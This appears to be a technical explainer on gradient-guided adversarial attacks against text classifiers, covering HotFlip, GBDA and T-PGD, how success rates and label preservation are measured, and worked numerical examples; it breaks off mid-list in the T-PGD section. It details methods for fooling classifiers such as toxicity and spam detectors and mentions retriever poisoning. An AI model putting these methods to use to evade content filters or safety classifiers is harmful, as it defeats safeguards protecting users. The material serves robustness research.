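# Gradient-guided token swaps against text classifiers: success rates and label preservation

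## What counts as a successful attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a review. An adversarial attack makes small changes to a text that the classifier labels correctly, to find a version that it labels wrongly. Researchers call the attacked classifier the victim. They run these attacks mainly to learn how much a classifier's good results on ordinary text depend on the exact wording, and some also add the changed texts to the training data.

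In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) surveyed this field and found that the vast majority of attacks change individual tokens. A token is the unit of text that a classifier takes in, which can be a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. A gradient-guided swap replaces one token with another and uses the derivatives of the classifier under attack to choose the replacement.

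### From text to label

A classifier calculates with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The simplest numerical form of a token is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary held only the five words *bad, best, film, top, worst*, *best* would be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and swapping it for *top* would move the 1 two places to the right. The attack in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses one-hot vectors for single characters, and *OutFlip* (2021) describes the same scheme for whole words.

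One-hot vectors don't show which tokens are similar, because *best* is as far from *top* as it is from *worst*. The classifier therefore uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers adjusted during training to be useful for the task. The character classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked uses 25 numbers per character. Later layers turn the embeddings into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

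The loss measures how bad the answer is. For classification it is usually the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the classifier assigned a probability of 57% to the correct label, World, for a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township. That is a loss of 0.56. After they changed one character, from "mood" to "mooP", the classifier assigned 95% to Science/Technology. This left at most 5% for World, so the loss rose to 3.0 or more.

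The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, here taken with respect to the input. For each entry of every one-hot vector, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry grew slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them and lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and edits the text to raise the loss. Because the gradient has entries for absent tokens as well as present ones, the attacker can use it to estimate the effect of each possible swap with little computation.

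Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, and an attack with that access is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the victim model's outputs, which may or may not include a probability for each label. *PivotAttack* (2026) works in the most restrictive version, the hard-label setting, where each query returns only the predicted label. An attacker in this setting can still use gradients by computing them on a different model and then trying the resulting texts on the victim. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) optimised texts against one older language model, GPT-2, and used them to attack another, BERT.

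Attackers also set limits on their own attacks. A budget caps the number or share of tokens that the attack may change; Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of the characters in a document. A constraint is a test that each swap must pass, such as requiring the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one.

### Two conditions

A changed text is a valid adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and its true label has not changed. The true label is the class that a competent reader would give the changed text. Guo and colleagues use nearly the same definition, in which an attack counts against the model if a typical human would label the changed text correctly but the model does not.

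A successful attack must preserve the text's true label. Otherwise the task would be trivial, since anyone can change a sentiment classifier's output by rewriting a favourable review as an unfavourable one.

Attacks on image classifiers can approximate the label condition with a distance, since shifting every pixel very slightly doesn't change what a picture shows. In text, even a small edit can change the meaning. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting the word *not*, which can negate a whole sentence at an edit distance of one token. An edit budget therefore doesn't reliably limit how much the meaning changes.

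Formal definitions tend to assume the label condition or replace it with something easier to compute. Roth and colleagues assume it by giving the changed text the original's label in their notation. *SEP-Attack* (2026) counts a success whenever the victim classifier's answer changes and the distance between the two texts stays under a threshold. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) require "semantic consistency", a similarity score above a threshold, reasoning that a text with the same meaning has the same label. This requirement is stricter than preserving the label, since replacing *film* with *comedy* in a favourable review changes what the review claims but leaves it favourable.

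Asking readers to label the changed text is a more direct test of whether the original label still holds. *LBA* (2026), which introduces a hard-label attack, reports a test in which ten volunteers labeled the sentiment of 50 changed texts per attack from each of two review collections. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed each changed text to five annotators and kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. Readers also make mistakes. In the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, crowd workers reached a median accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered news items, so a reader's rejection of the original label does not prove that the swap changed it.

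### Four possible outcomes

A swap can change the text's true label, the victim classifier's prediction, both, or neither. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line from a film review, "It ranks among willams' best screen work" (spelling in the original). Its true label and the victim's prediction are both positive. One swap replaces *best* with *top*, which keeps the true label positive, and another replaces it with *worst*, which makes the true label negative.

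| Swap | True label afterwards | Victim's answer afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *best* → *top* | positive (kept) | positive (kept) | The victim is right; the attack has failed |
| *best* → *top* | positive (kept) | negative (changed) | The victim is wrong; this is a valid adversarial example |
| *best* → *worst* | negative (changed) | positive (kept) | The victim is wrong, by failing to react to a real change |
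| *best* → *worst* | negative (changed) | negative (changed) | The victim is right; the attack has failed |

In the last row, the attack changed the victim's label, but it also made the review negative, so the new label is correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point about changing *good* to *bad* in "this was a good movie", where the model's label should change. An attack program that compares only the victim's labels before and after will count both this row and the valid example as successes. Even Zhou and colleagues are not quite consistent. Their table of cases marks the last row as no misclassification, but their formula for misclassification requires only that the label differ from the earlier one, as it does in that row.

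When edits change both a text's true label and the victim's initially correct answer, the new answer is always correct if there are two classes but can be wrong if there are more. For example, if edits turn a World story into a Business story and the victim answers Sports, the victim has made a real mistake. However, the text still fails the label condition and provides little evidence about how the victim handles harmless rewording.

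In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call the valid example in the second row "fickle" and the unresponsive victim in the third row "obstinate". The usual success rates measure only fickleness. Attacks on a useless classifier that answered "positive" to everything would have a success rate of zero, because no swap could change its answer.

### Success rates and accuracy after attack

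Suppose a test set has *n* texts, of which the victim classifies *c* correctly before the attack. The attack changes the victim's answer on *s* of those *c* texts, and in *v* of these *s* cases the changed text keeps its true label and is therefore a valid adversarial example. Then:

- clean accuracy = *c* / *n*
- raw success rate = *s* / *c*
- valid success rate = *v* / *c*
- accuracy after attack = (*c* − *s*) / *n*

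Some authors report a raw success rate, usually under the name "attack success rate" or ASR, and others report accuracy after attack. The two are easy to convert, because accuracy after attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − raw success rate). Rearranged, this gives

raw success rate = 1 − (accuracy after attack / clean accuracy).

Guo and colleagues report that their white-box attack lowered BERT's accuracy on a collection of news items from 95.1% to 2.5%. The raw success rate, the share of correct answers that the attack changed, is 1 − 2.5/95.1, or 97.4%. Accuracy after an attack can also be calculated from the success rate. The character classifier of Ebrahimi and colleagues misclassified 8.27% of unaltered news items, and their attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. If that success rate covers only items classified correctly before the attack, as their rate for word swaps does,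 accuracy after the attack was about 1.7%.

The raw success rate and accuracy after attack both compare the classifier's prediction with the label of the original text, so neither depends on the true label of the changed text. Suppose readers found that half of the 926 changed texts had acquired a new true label. The valid success rate would be 463/951, or 48.7%, but the raw success rate would remain at 97.4% and accuracy after attack at 2.5%. Accuracy after attack can therefore count a correct prediction on a changed text as an error.

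The denominator is the number of texts the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, which excludes mistakes it would have made anyway. If a classifier gets 60% of its texts right and the success rate is the share of all texts misclassified after the attack, an attack that changes nothing scores 40%. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through audio, uses the same denominator for the same reason. Text classifiers with two labels provide another reason to exclude texts that were initially misclassified. If an attack changes the classifier's wrong answer without changing the text's true label, the new answer is correct, but a program that checks only for a change would count it as a success.

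Published rates also differ in what they count as a success. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted their success rate against the victim's confidence, counting a wrong answer only if the victim gave it at least a certain probability. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack still fooled the victim on more than 90% of texts. Wang and colleagues report a "curated" success rate that is stricter than the valid success rate defined above. A changed text counted only if annotators judged that it kept its label and it also fooled two further models. If the attack swapped words, it could alter no more than 15% of them. These criteria exclude some texts that are genuine adversarial examples against one victim. The revised rate of Zhou and colleagues counts only texts that a language model scores highly enough for similarity of meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, so it depends on the chosen cut-off.

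Constraints affect even the raw success rate, because the attack cannot use swaps that violate them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words in film reviews under strict constraints, they obtained 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the correctly classified texts. A raw success rate therefore has little meaning unless it is reported with the victim model, attack, budget and constraints.

### The datasets

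Most of the measurements come from a small number of public collections, each with labels that people or the source of the text supplied.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | News items | World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative |
| MR | Short extracts from film reviews | Positive, negative |
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews | Positive, negative |
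| Yelp | Customers' reviews of businesses | Positive, negative |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences, based on photo captions | Entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| MNLI | Pairs of sentences from many genres | Entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| RTE | Pairs based on news and Wikipedia text | Entailment, no entailment |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence | The sentence contains the answer, or does not |
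| QQP | Pairs of questions from the website Quora | Same meaning, different meaning |
| Enron spam | E-mails | Spam, legitimate |

In the samples that Zhou and colleagues drew, texts averaged 10 words for SST-2, 21 for MR, 37 for AG News, 133 for Yelp and 234 for IMDB. A limit of 10% of the words therefore allows one swap in an average-length SST-2 sentence and 23 in an average-length IMDB review.

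SNLI, MNLI and RTE are inference datasets in which the classifier must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. SNLI and MNLI also distinguish hypotheses that the premise contradicts from those it neither entails nor contradicts. The true label in these datasets, as in QNLI and QQP, depends on both texts, so an attacker who edits one has to preserve its relation to the other, and a reader who checks the result needs to see both.

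## How does a gradient choose which token to swap?

Ebrahimi and colleagues developed HotFlip, an attack that uses one gradient to estimate the effect of every possible single-token swap. They designed it for characters and then adapted it to whole words. Other researchers have since taken the technique beyond text classifiers, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) lists attacks on search systems and large language models that use HotFlip or a similar method.

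The estimate takes one forward pass, which computes the classifier's answer and the loss, and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input to compute the gradient. Without the gradient, an attacker would need a separate forward pass to test each swap.

### The estimated effect of one swap

Replacing token *a* with token *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1 in the one-hot vector at that position. The swap is therefore a vector *v* with −1 at the old token, +1 at the new one and 0 everywhere else, including at all other positions in the text. In the five-word vocabulary *bad, best, film, top, worst*, the swap from *best* to *top* is (0, −1, 0, +1, 0) at that position. Adding *v* to the one-hot form of the original text, *x*, gives the one-hot form of the changed text.

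If *J* is the loss, the loss after the swap is *J*(*x* + *v*). Calculus gives a straight-line approximation to it, the first-order Taylor expansion:

*J*(*x* + *v*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + ∇*J*(*x*) · *v*

The last term is the directional derivative of the loss along *v*, the rate at which the loss starts to change as the input moves from the old text towards the new one. HotFlip uses it as the first-order estimate of the swap's effect. Since *v* has only two entries that aren't zero, the dot product comes down to a subtraction. Write *g*(*t*) for the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token *t* at the chosen position. Then

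estimated increase in loss = *g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*)

The backward pass has already computed every *g*, so the attacker only has to find the position and new token with the largest difference.

Most later work writes the same quantity in terms of embeddings. A classifier turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by picking out one row of its table, so by the chain rule *g*(*t*) is the dot product of token *t*'s embedding, *e*(*t*), with the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, *h*. Substituting this into the formula above gives

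estimated increase in loss = (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *h*

or the new embedding minus the old one, times the gradient. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used this form to attack translation models. When an attacker compares candidates for a single position, the old embedding is the same for all of them and can be left out, as Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) could not do in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, where the search ran over every position at once.

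Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes one dot product per token at each position. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that, for every model they considered, this took less computation than one forward pass.

### A worked example

A very simple sentiment classifier could give each word a number and add the numbers to get a score *z*. In "This was a good movie", *good* counts 1.0, *movie* counts 0.2, and the other words count 0, so *z* = 1.2. The classifier answers "positive" if *z* is above zero. Its loss for the label "positive" is log(1 + exp(−*z*)), which is 0.26 here and corresponds to a 77% probability for that label.

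The slope of the loss at *z* = 1.2 is −0.23, so the loss rises by about 0.23 for each unit that *z* falls. In this classifier, a word's embedding is a single number, and the gradient with respect to it is −0.23 at every position. Replacing *good* (1.0) with *bad* (−1.2) should therefore raise the loss by an estimated (−1.2 − 1.0) × (−0.23), or 0.51. Running the classifier on the new sentence gives the true change.

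| Replacement for *good* | Its number | New *z* | Estimated increase in loss | True increase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bad* | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.51 | 1.05 | negative |
| *fine* | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | negative |
| *decent* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | positive |

All three estimates are too low. The loss curve gets steeper as *z* falls, reaching a slope of −0.73 at *z* = −1.0, but the estimates use a slope of −0.23 throughout. The error grows with the size of the change in *z*. The estimate is 77% of the true increase in loss for *decent* and 49% for *bad*.

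This matters when the attacker wants to know whether a swap changes the answer. The answer changes when *z* drops below zero, which requires the loss to rise by 0.43. The estimated increase is above that threshold for *bad* and below it for *fine*, at 0.30, but the true increase for *fine* is 0.48, so *fine* also changes the answer. *Fine* is the more useful swap because *bad* makes the review itself unfavourable. An attacker who relied only on the estimates would overlook *fine*, but could find it by running one forward pass on "This was a fine movie".

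The estimates also cover the other positions. Replacing *movie* with *bad* has an estimated effect of 0.32, slightly more than replacing *good* with *fine*, although "This was a good bad" is ungrammatical. The gradient doesn't account for grammar or meaning, so an attacker who wants to preserve them has to add separate constraints.

### How accurate the estimate is on real models

In the worked example, the estimates are too small but rank the three words correctly. The ranking is always correct in that classifier because each word affects the loss only through the sum *z*, and the loss always rises as *z* falls. A neural network combines words in more complicated ways, so a swap with a steep initial slope can have little effect, and the ranking can be wrong too.

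Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tested gradient estimates on a translation model that reads German characters. They changed one character in every word of each test sentence, choosing the flip with the highest estimated rise in loss, and compared the summed estimates with the true rise. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they match, was 0.61. The estimates also varied less than the true increases. Some of the disagreement may come from flips affecting one another, since the test changed every word at once and a sum of separate estimates can't capture those effects.

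*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compares each token's rank according to the gradient with its true rank, in attacks on retrievers, the models that find relevant passages for a search query. The gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. An attacker who takes the first suggestion will therefore usually miss the best swap, but a short list of suggestions has a fair chance of containing it.

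The usual remedy is to shortlist candidates by gradient and then run the model on each one. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, tried the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position and kept the one with the best actual loss. They call a shortlist of at least ten "critical" to strong results. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants documents where a language model will retrieve them, adds a filter between the two stages. From the candidates with the best gradient estimates, it keeps those most predictable in context according to a language model, and computes the exact loss only for those.

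The success rate also depends on how the shortlist is chosen. The version of HotFlip common in attacks on retrievers picks one position at random and tries the top-ranked tokens there. Su and colleagues instead divided the same number of trials among all positions, for example trying the top five tokens at each of 30 positions rather than the top 150 at one. They also added a rule for moving on to lower-ranked candidates when the first batch fails. With both changes, their success rates against one retriever were 15.24% and 17.44% higher on two collections of questions.

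Attackers can also make the estimate more accurate by considering only small changes to the embedding. Michel and colleagues limited replacements to the ten words with the closest embeddings, partly because these words are often related to the original and partly because the straight-line approximation is more reliable over short distances. In the worked example, the relative error is smallest for *decent*, the word closest to *good*.

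In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the shortlist method to four versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. Their program chose positions at random, tested the 50 tokens with the highest estimates at each, and made the best swap only if it raised the loss. These swaps disrupted the models' predictions more than random tokens at the same positions did. But each random swap was a single draw, while each gradient-guided swap was the best of 50 tested, so some of the advantage may come from the testing. Isolating the gradient's contribution would require a comparison with the best of 50 random tokens.

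Choosing swaps by gradient assumes that the gradient reflects what the model's answer depends on. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes sentiment classifiers altered to have misleading gradients. Against one of them, HotFlip typically wasted its first swap on the first word. One swap changed the original classifier's answer for 31.7% of the texts, while a similar share, 31.4%, took two swaps on the altered classifier. A classifier can therefore look harder to attack because its gradients are uninformative, even if its answers are just as sensitive to the right swap.

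### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip calls replacing one character with another a flip, and it treats inserting or deleting a character as a series of flips. It pads every word to a fixed length with blank characters. Inserting "!" into *past* to make *pas!t* then takes two flips, since the *t* becomes "!" and the blank after it becomes *t*. Deleting the first letter of *lowered* to make *owered* takes seven, because the remaining six letters each move one place to the left and the last place becomes blank.

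The estimated effect of such an edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips. An edit with more flips is a longer vector, so its sum isn't directly comparable with the estimate for a single flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the vector's length. An edit of *N* flips has *N* entries of −1 and *N* of +1, so its length is √(2*N*), which is 1.41 for a single flip and 3.74 for the deletion in *lowered*. In their later work on translation, they found that this correction made little difference.

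### Choosing several swaps

One swap is often not enough to change the classifier's answer. The simplest way to find more swaps is a greedy search, which makes the swap with the highest estimate, computes a new gradient on the changed text, and repeats until the answer changes or the budget runs out.

The new gradient is necessary because each swap changes the effect of the next. In the worked example, replacing *movie* with a word that counts 0 has an estimated effect of 0.05 on the original review. After *fine* replaces *good*, the slope of the loss is −0.52 instead of −0.23, and the estimate for the same swap rises to 0.10, close to its true effect of 0.11. A program can skip this step and make all its swaps from the first gradient, as Ebrahimi and colleagues do when they generate training examples, because speed matters more there.

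A greedy search never undoes a swap, even if a different first choice would have led to a better combination. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partly edited texts at every step. With a beam of ten, the program computes a gradient for each current text, scores the possible next edits to all of them, and keeps the ten best results.

HotFlip scores a sequence of edits by adding up the estimated change in loss from each edit, computed on the text just before that edit. The errors in these estimates also add up. In the translation study, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou instead added only the estimate for the next edit to the true loss of the text so far. This worked better and required no extra computation, because the forward pass needed for the gradient already gives the true loss.

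*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) compared search methods by attacking a character-level classifier that detects toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions and counting the character flips needed to change its answer. The most thorough version it tested, HotFlip+, uses the estimates to discard weak candidates and then runs the classifier on the rest. The times below are calculated from the paper's reported slow-downs relative to a faster attack that took 12 milliseconds per flip.

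| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, 85% of comments | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position and character | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |
| Greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 s |
| Beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 s |
| Beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 s |
| HotFlip+ (beam of 3, with forward passes) | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 s |

The third column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities and need many flips. On the other comments, greedy search does almost as well as a beam of ten, so nearly all of the beam's advantage comes from texts that need long sequences of edits. Checking candidates with forward passes reduces the number of flips in both groups, from an average of 2.16 to 1.66 on the easier comments, but nearly triples the running time per comment overall. Even greedy search needs far fewer flips than random changes, so the gradient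 estimates are useful despite their errors.

### The saving in computation

With a beam of *b* texts and a budget of *r* edits, HotFlip needs on the order of *b* · *r* forward passes and the same number of backward passes. A search that computes the exact loss for every possible swap needs on the order of *b* · *r* · *L* · *V* forward passes, where *L* is the text length and *V* the alphabet size.

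Suppose a news item has 200 characters, making it a little shorter than the average AG News item, which has 39 words according to *Hierarchical Neural Network Approaches for Long Document Classification* (2022). A budget of 10% allows 20 edits. *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification ?* (2017) uses an alphabet of 69 characters. The beam holds ten texts.

- HotFlip: 10 × 20 = 200 forward passes and 200 backward passes
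- exhaustive scoring: 10 × 20 × 200 × 69 = 2,760,000 forward passes

At a thousand passes per second, HotFlip would take 0.4 seconds and exhaustive scoring would take 46 minutes. Re-scoring the 50 best candidates with the classifier for each text in the beam at every step would add 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 forward passes, or ten seconds, to HotFlip's time.

Using the gradient saves more computation when the tokens are words or pieces of words, because the vocabulary is much bigger. Su and colleagues give the example of a 30-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500. Testing every single-token swap once would take about 975,000 forward passes, and there are about 10¹³⁵ possible passages.

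### HotFlip against a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier trained to sort AG News items into four categories. The classifier builds a vector for each word by applying 1,000 learned filters, each covering six characters. A two-layer LSTM network with 500 hidden units then processes the word vectors one at a time, in order. The classifier was a strong model in 2017, when it did better on AG News than a system that had recently held the best results on some benchmarks.

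The attack used a beam of ten and could change up to 10% of the characters in a text. It could make an edit only if the resulting string was not a word in the vocabulary. Without this constraint, changing a single character can change the meaning of a text. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou give the German example of *nacht* ("night") and *nackt* ("naked"), where a translation model should change its output. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that image generators may also draw a different object when changing one character turns the object's name into another word.

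In the main experiment, on a tenth of the test set, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.9 in over 90% of cases. Greedy search was less effective, particularly at producing such confident errors. Random character changes, tested by querying the classifier without using its gradients, were also less effective than the gradient-guided attack.

With the required probability lowered to 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. That is about eight characters in a text of 200, so the published examples in which one changed letter fools the classifier are easier than average. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

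The success rate of 98.16% comes from a separate robustness test, which compared this undefended classifier with versions trained to resist attacks. That test covered all 7,600 test items, allowed only flips, and counted any wrong answer as a success, regardless of the classifier's confidence. So the higher figure doesn't mean that flips alone work better than flips combined with insertions and deletions.

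The classifier's treatment of misspelled words helps explain the high rates. A model that reads whole words typically replaces any word it doesn't know with a single "unknown" token. A character-level model computes a vector for any string, and a small change in spelling can move that vector close to that of an unrelated word. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the nearest words for several edited strings. For *loral*, made from *local*, the closest were *moral* and *coral*, and for *taln*, made from *talk*, they included *tall*, *tale* and *talent*. Neither list included the original word. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it happens.

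### Whether readers still see the right label

To test whether the edits changed the true label, Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 news items, with at least three workers per item. The set contained 150 items from each category, and the classifier had originally labeled all of them correctly. The researchers left half unaltered and used HotFlip to change the other half so that the classifier mislabeled all of them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the changed ones.

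The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to zero on items that readers could label almost as well as before. This is good evidence that most of the attack's successes on these items were valid adversarial examples, but weaker evidence of the exact share. The two halves contained different news items, and with 300 in each, the gap of 1.78 percentage points could easily be due to chance or could understate a somewhat larger true effect. Median accuracy per worker also doesn't show which items lost their label, so it can't be converted directly into a valid success rate.

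Gil and colleagues obtained a similar result with toxic comments. They trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's edits and asked five annotators to judge a mix of toxic, non-toxic and attacked comments. The annotators marked 89.8% of the unaltered toxic comments as toxic and 87.6% of the attacked ones.

Both studies concern misspellings, which readers can usually correct from context. But a reader who sees *bad* in place of *good* has no reason to suspect an error, so the word-level attack, which had a 2% success rate, needed strict constraints.

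## How do later gradient methods search over many swaps at once?

HotFlip estimates the effect of one swap at a time, which can mislead when two or more tokens have to change together. Each change may do nothing on its own, or even lower the loss, so a greedy search never makes the first change.

When the tokenizer splits a word into four pieces, turning it into another four-piece word takes up to four swaps, and the strings in between are usually not words. Trying every combination is too slow. BERT-Attack, a black-box attack from 2020, considers up to 48 substitutes per piece, which Tuck and Verma (2026) note in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* gives a four-piece word 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, candidates.

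In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point to another weakness. The distance between two tokens' embeddings is often too large for the straight-line approximation to hold, as with *good* and *bad* in the worked example.

Some later methods make the choice of tokens continuous, so they can adjust many positions at once in small steps. Others use the gradient only to find which words to change.

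### GBDA: optimising probabilities instead of tokens

Guo and colleagues' Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) adjusts probabilities during the search rather than editing the text itself. It gives each token in the vocabulary a probability at every position, then changes these probabilities by gradient descent until texts drawn from them tend to fool the victim classifier.

The attack stores a matrix Θ with one row for each of the text's *n* tokens and one column for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities for that position. Each row starts with 12 or 15 in the original token's column and 0 in the others. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a starting probability of 84% or 99%, respectively.

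The aim is to find the Θ that gives the lowest average loss over the texts drawn from it. But drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice. A tiny change in a probability leaves most draws exactly as they were, so the loss of a drawn text provides no gradient for Θ. GBDA gets round this by feeding the victim mixtures of tokens. The embedding of a mixture is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their shares:

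*e*(mixture) = Σ (share of token *j*) × *e*(*j*)

If one token has the whole share, this is its ordinary embedding.

To imitate random draws, GBDA computes the shares with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax. At each position,

share of token *j* = exp((Θ*ⱼ* + *gⱼ*) / *T*) / Σ*ₖ* exp((Θ*ₖ* + *gₖ*) / *T*)

Here *g* is random noise, drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the token with the largest Θ + *g* is a random draw from exactly the softmax probabilities. The temperature *T* controls how close the mixture comes to that single token. The example below uses a vocabulary of three words and one set of noise values.

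| | *best* | *top* | *worst* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in Θ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Entry plus noise | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Share at *T* = 1 | 38.7% | 57.8% | 3.5% |
| Share at *T* = 0.1 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

In this draw, the noise happens to give *top* the largest share. At a temperature of 1, the victim receives a blend of the three words, and at 0.1 almost pure *top*. Low temperatures therefore give mixtures that resemble real text, but they make the shares jump from one token to another, which makes the gradient less reliable.

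GBDA gives every position a mixture at the same time, so the gradient at one position reflects the changes being tried at all the others. This lets GBDA search over combinations without listing them.

For the loss, GBDA uses the victim's scores before the softmax:

margin loss = max(score of the correct label − highest score of any other label + κ, 0)

GBDA minimizes this margin loss instead of raising the log-loss as HotFlip does. Suppose κ is 5, the correct label scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong label scores 1. The loss is 8, and it reaches zero once a wrong label leads by 5. A larger lead doesn't reduce the loss further. Guo and colleagues chose κ from 3, 5 and 10.

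### Penalties for fluency and similarity

The margin loss alone would favour any text that fools the victim, including gibberish, so GBDA adds two penalties. The first is the text's negative log-likelihood (NLL) under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. The NLL is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, so it is low for predictable text. For a mixture, GBDA averages over the tokens at each position, weighted by their shares. The language model must split text into tokens the same way the victim does, and Guo and colleagues trained one for their attack on BERT.

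The second penalty uses BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings that take context into account. For each token of the original, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the changed text, and then averages these similarities with more weight on rare tokens. The penalty is 1 minus the result. Over many random mixtures, GBDA minimises the average of

margin loss + λ₁ × NLL + λ₂ × (1 − BERTScore)

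Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 20 and 200. Each search ran for 100 rounds, with ten mixtures per round.

One of their examples shows the effect of the fluency penalty. The original news item reports that the European Commission will approve talks with Turkey. The attack produced "eurozone Union" and talks with "Barcelona" when it used the penalty, and "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations" when it didn't.

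Both penalties are soft, so they raise the total loss without ruling out any swap. At λ₂ = 20, a swap that lowers BERTScore by 0.05 adds a penalty of 1, but it still lowers the total loss if it reduces the margin loss by more than 1. At λ₂ = 200, the penalty for the same swap is 10. Raising λ₂ makes the edits milder, but the attack then needs more queries to fool another model.

In an MNLI pair about pesticides, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The original contradiction depended on *no*, so the swap probably changed the true label as well as the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues cite this swap as evidence that their penalties preserve parts of speech, although *no* is a determiner and *varying* works as an adjective.

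### From probabilities back to text

After the optimisation, GBDA draws whole tokens from the final probabilities to make real texts. It draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the victim misclassifies. Guo and colleagues applied no other test at this stage, though they note that an attacker could add one.

The check is necessary because the search optimises mixtures, and a low loss for a mixture doesn't guarantee a low loss for a text drawn from it. GBDA also draws each position independently. If the probabilities at two neighbouring positions are split between *New York* and *Los Angeles*, some draws will read *New Angeles*. Drawing repeatedly makes it more likely that one text fools the victim, but it doesn't favour texts that make sense.

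Re-tokenisation can also spoil an attack, because GBDA chooses tokens but a deployed classifier usually receives plain text and splits it again. In one example, GBDA chose *jui* and *cy*, but the tokeniser split *juicy* into *juic* and *y*. Such mismatches affected about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues calculated their results after re-tokenisation, so the reported accuracies include this effect. An attacker can avoid the mismatch by drawing new samples until the text splits back into the chosen tokens.

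The relaxation lets the attack change many positions together and use any penalty that has a gradient. It also produces many related texts to try on other models. When Guo and colleagues transferred attacks from GPT-2 to BERT, they sampled up to 1,000 texts per item and needed only BERT's predicted labels.

However, GBDA can't insert or delete tokens. It also optimises far more numbers than it needs. A 50-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 requires 1.5 million entries in Θ, even if only a few tokens change in the final text.

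### Small steps in embedding space

Yuan and colleagues adapt projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers. The attack repeatedly changes the input by a small step along the gradient, keeping the total change within a set distance of the original. Their version, T-PGD, applies these steps to a text's embeddings.

After a few steps, the embeddings no longer match any real tokens, so the attack needs a way back to text. T-PGD uses the masked-language-model head of BERT, the output layer that BERT trained with to fill in hidden words. The head can also turn the vectors in BERT's middle layers into the most likely token at each position. The search runs as follows:

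1. Hide one random word and add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run the embeddings through the first layers of a local BERT model and convert the result into text.
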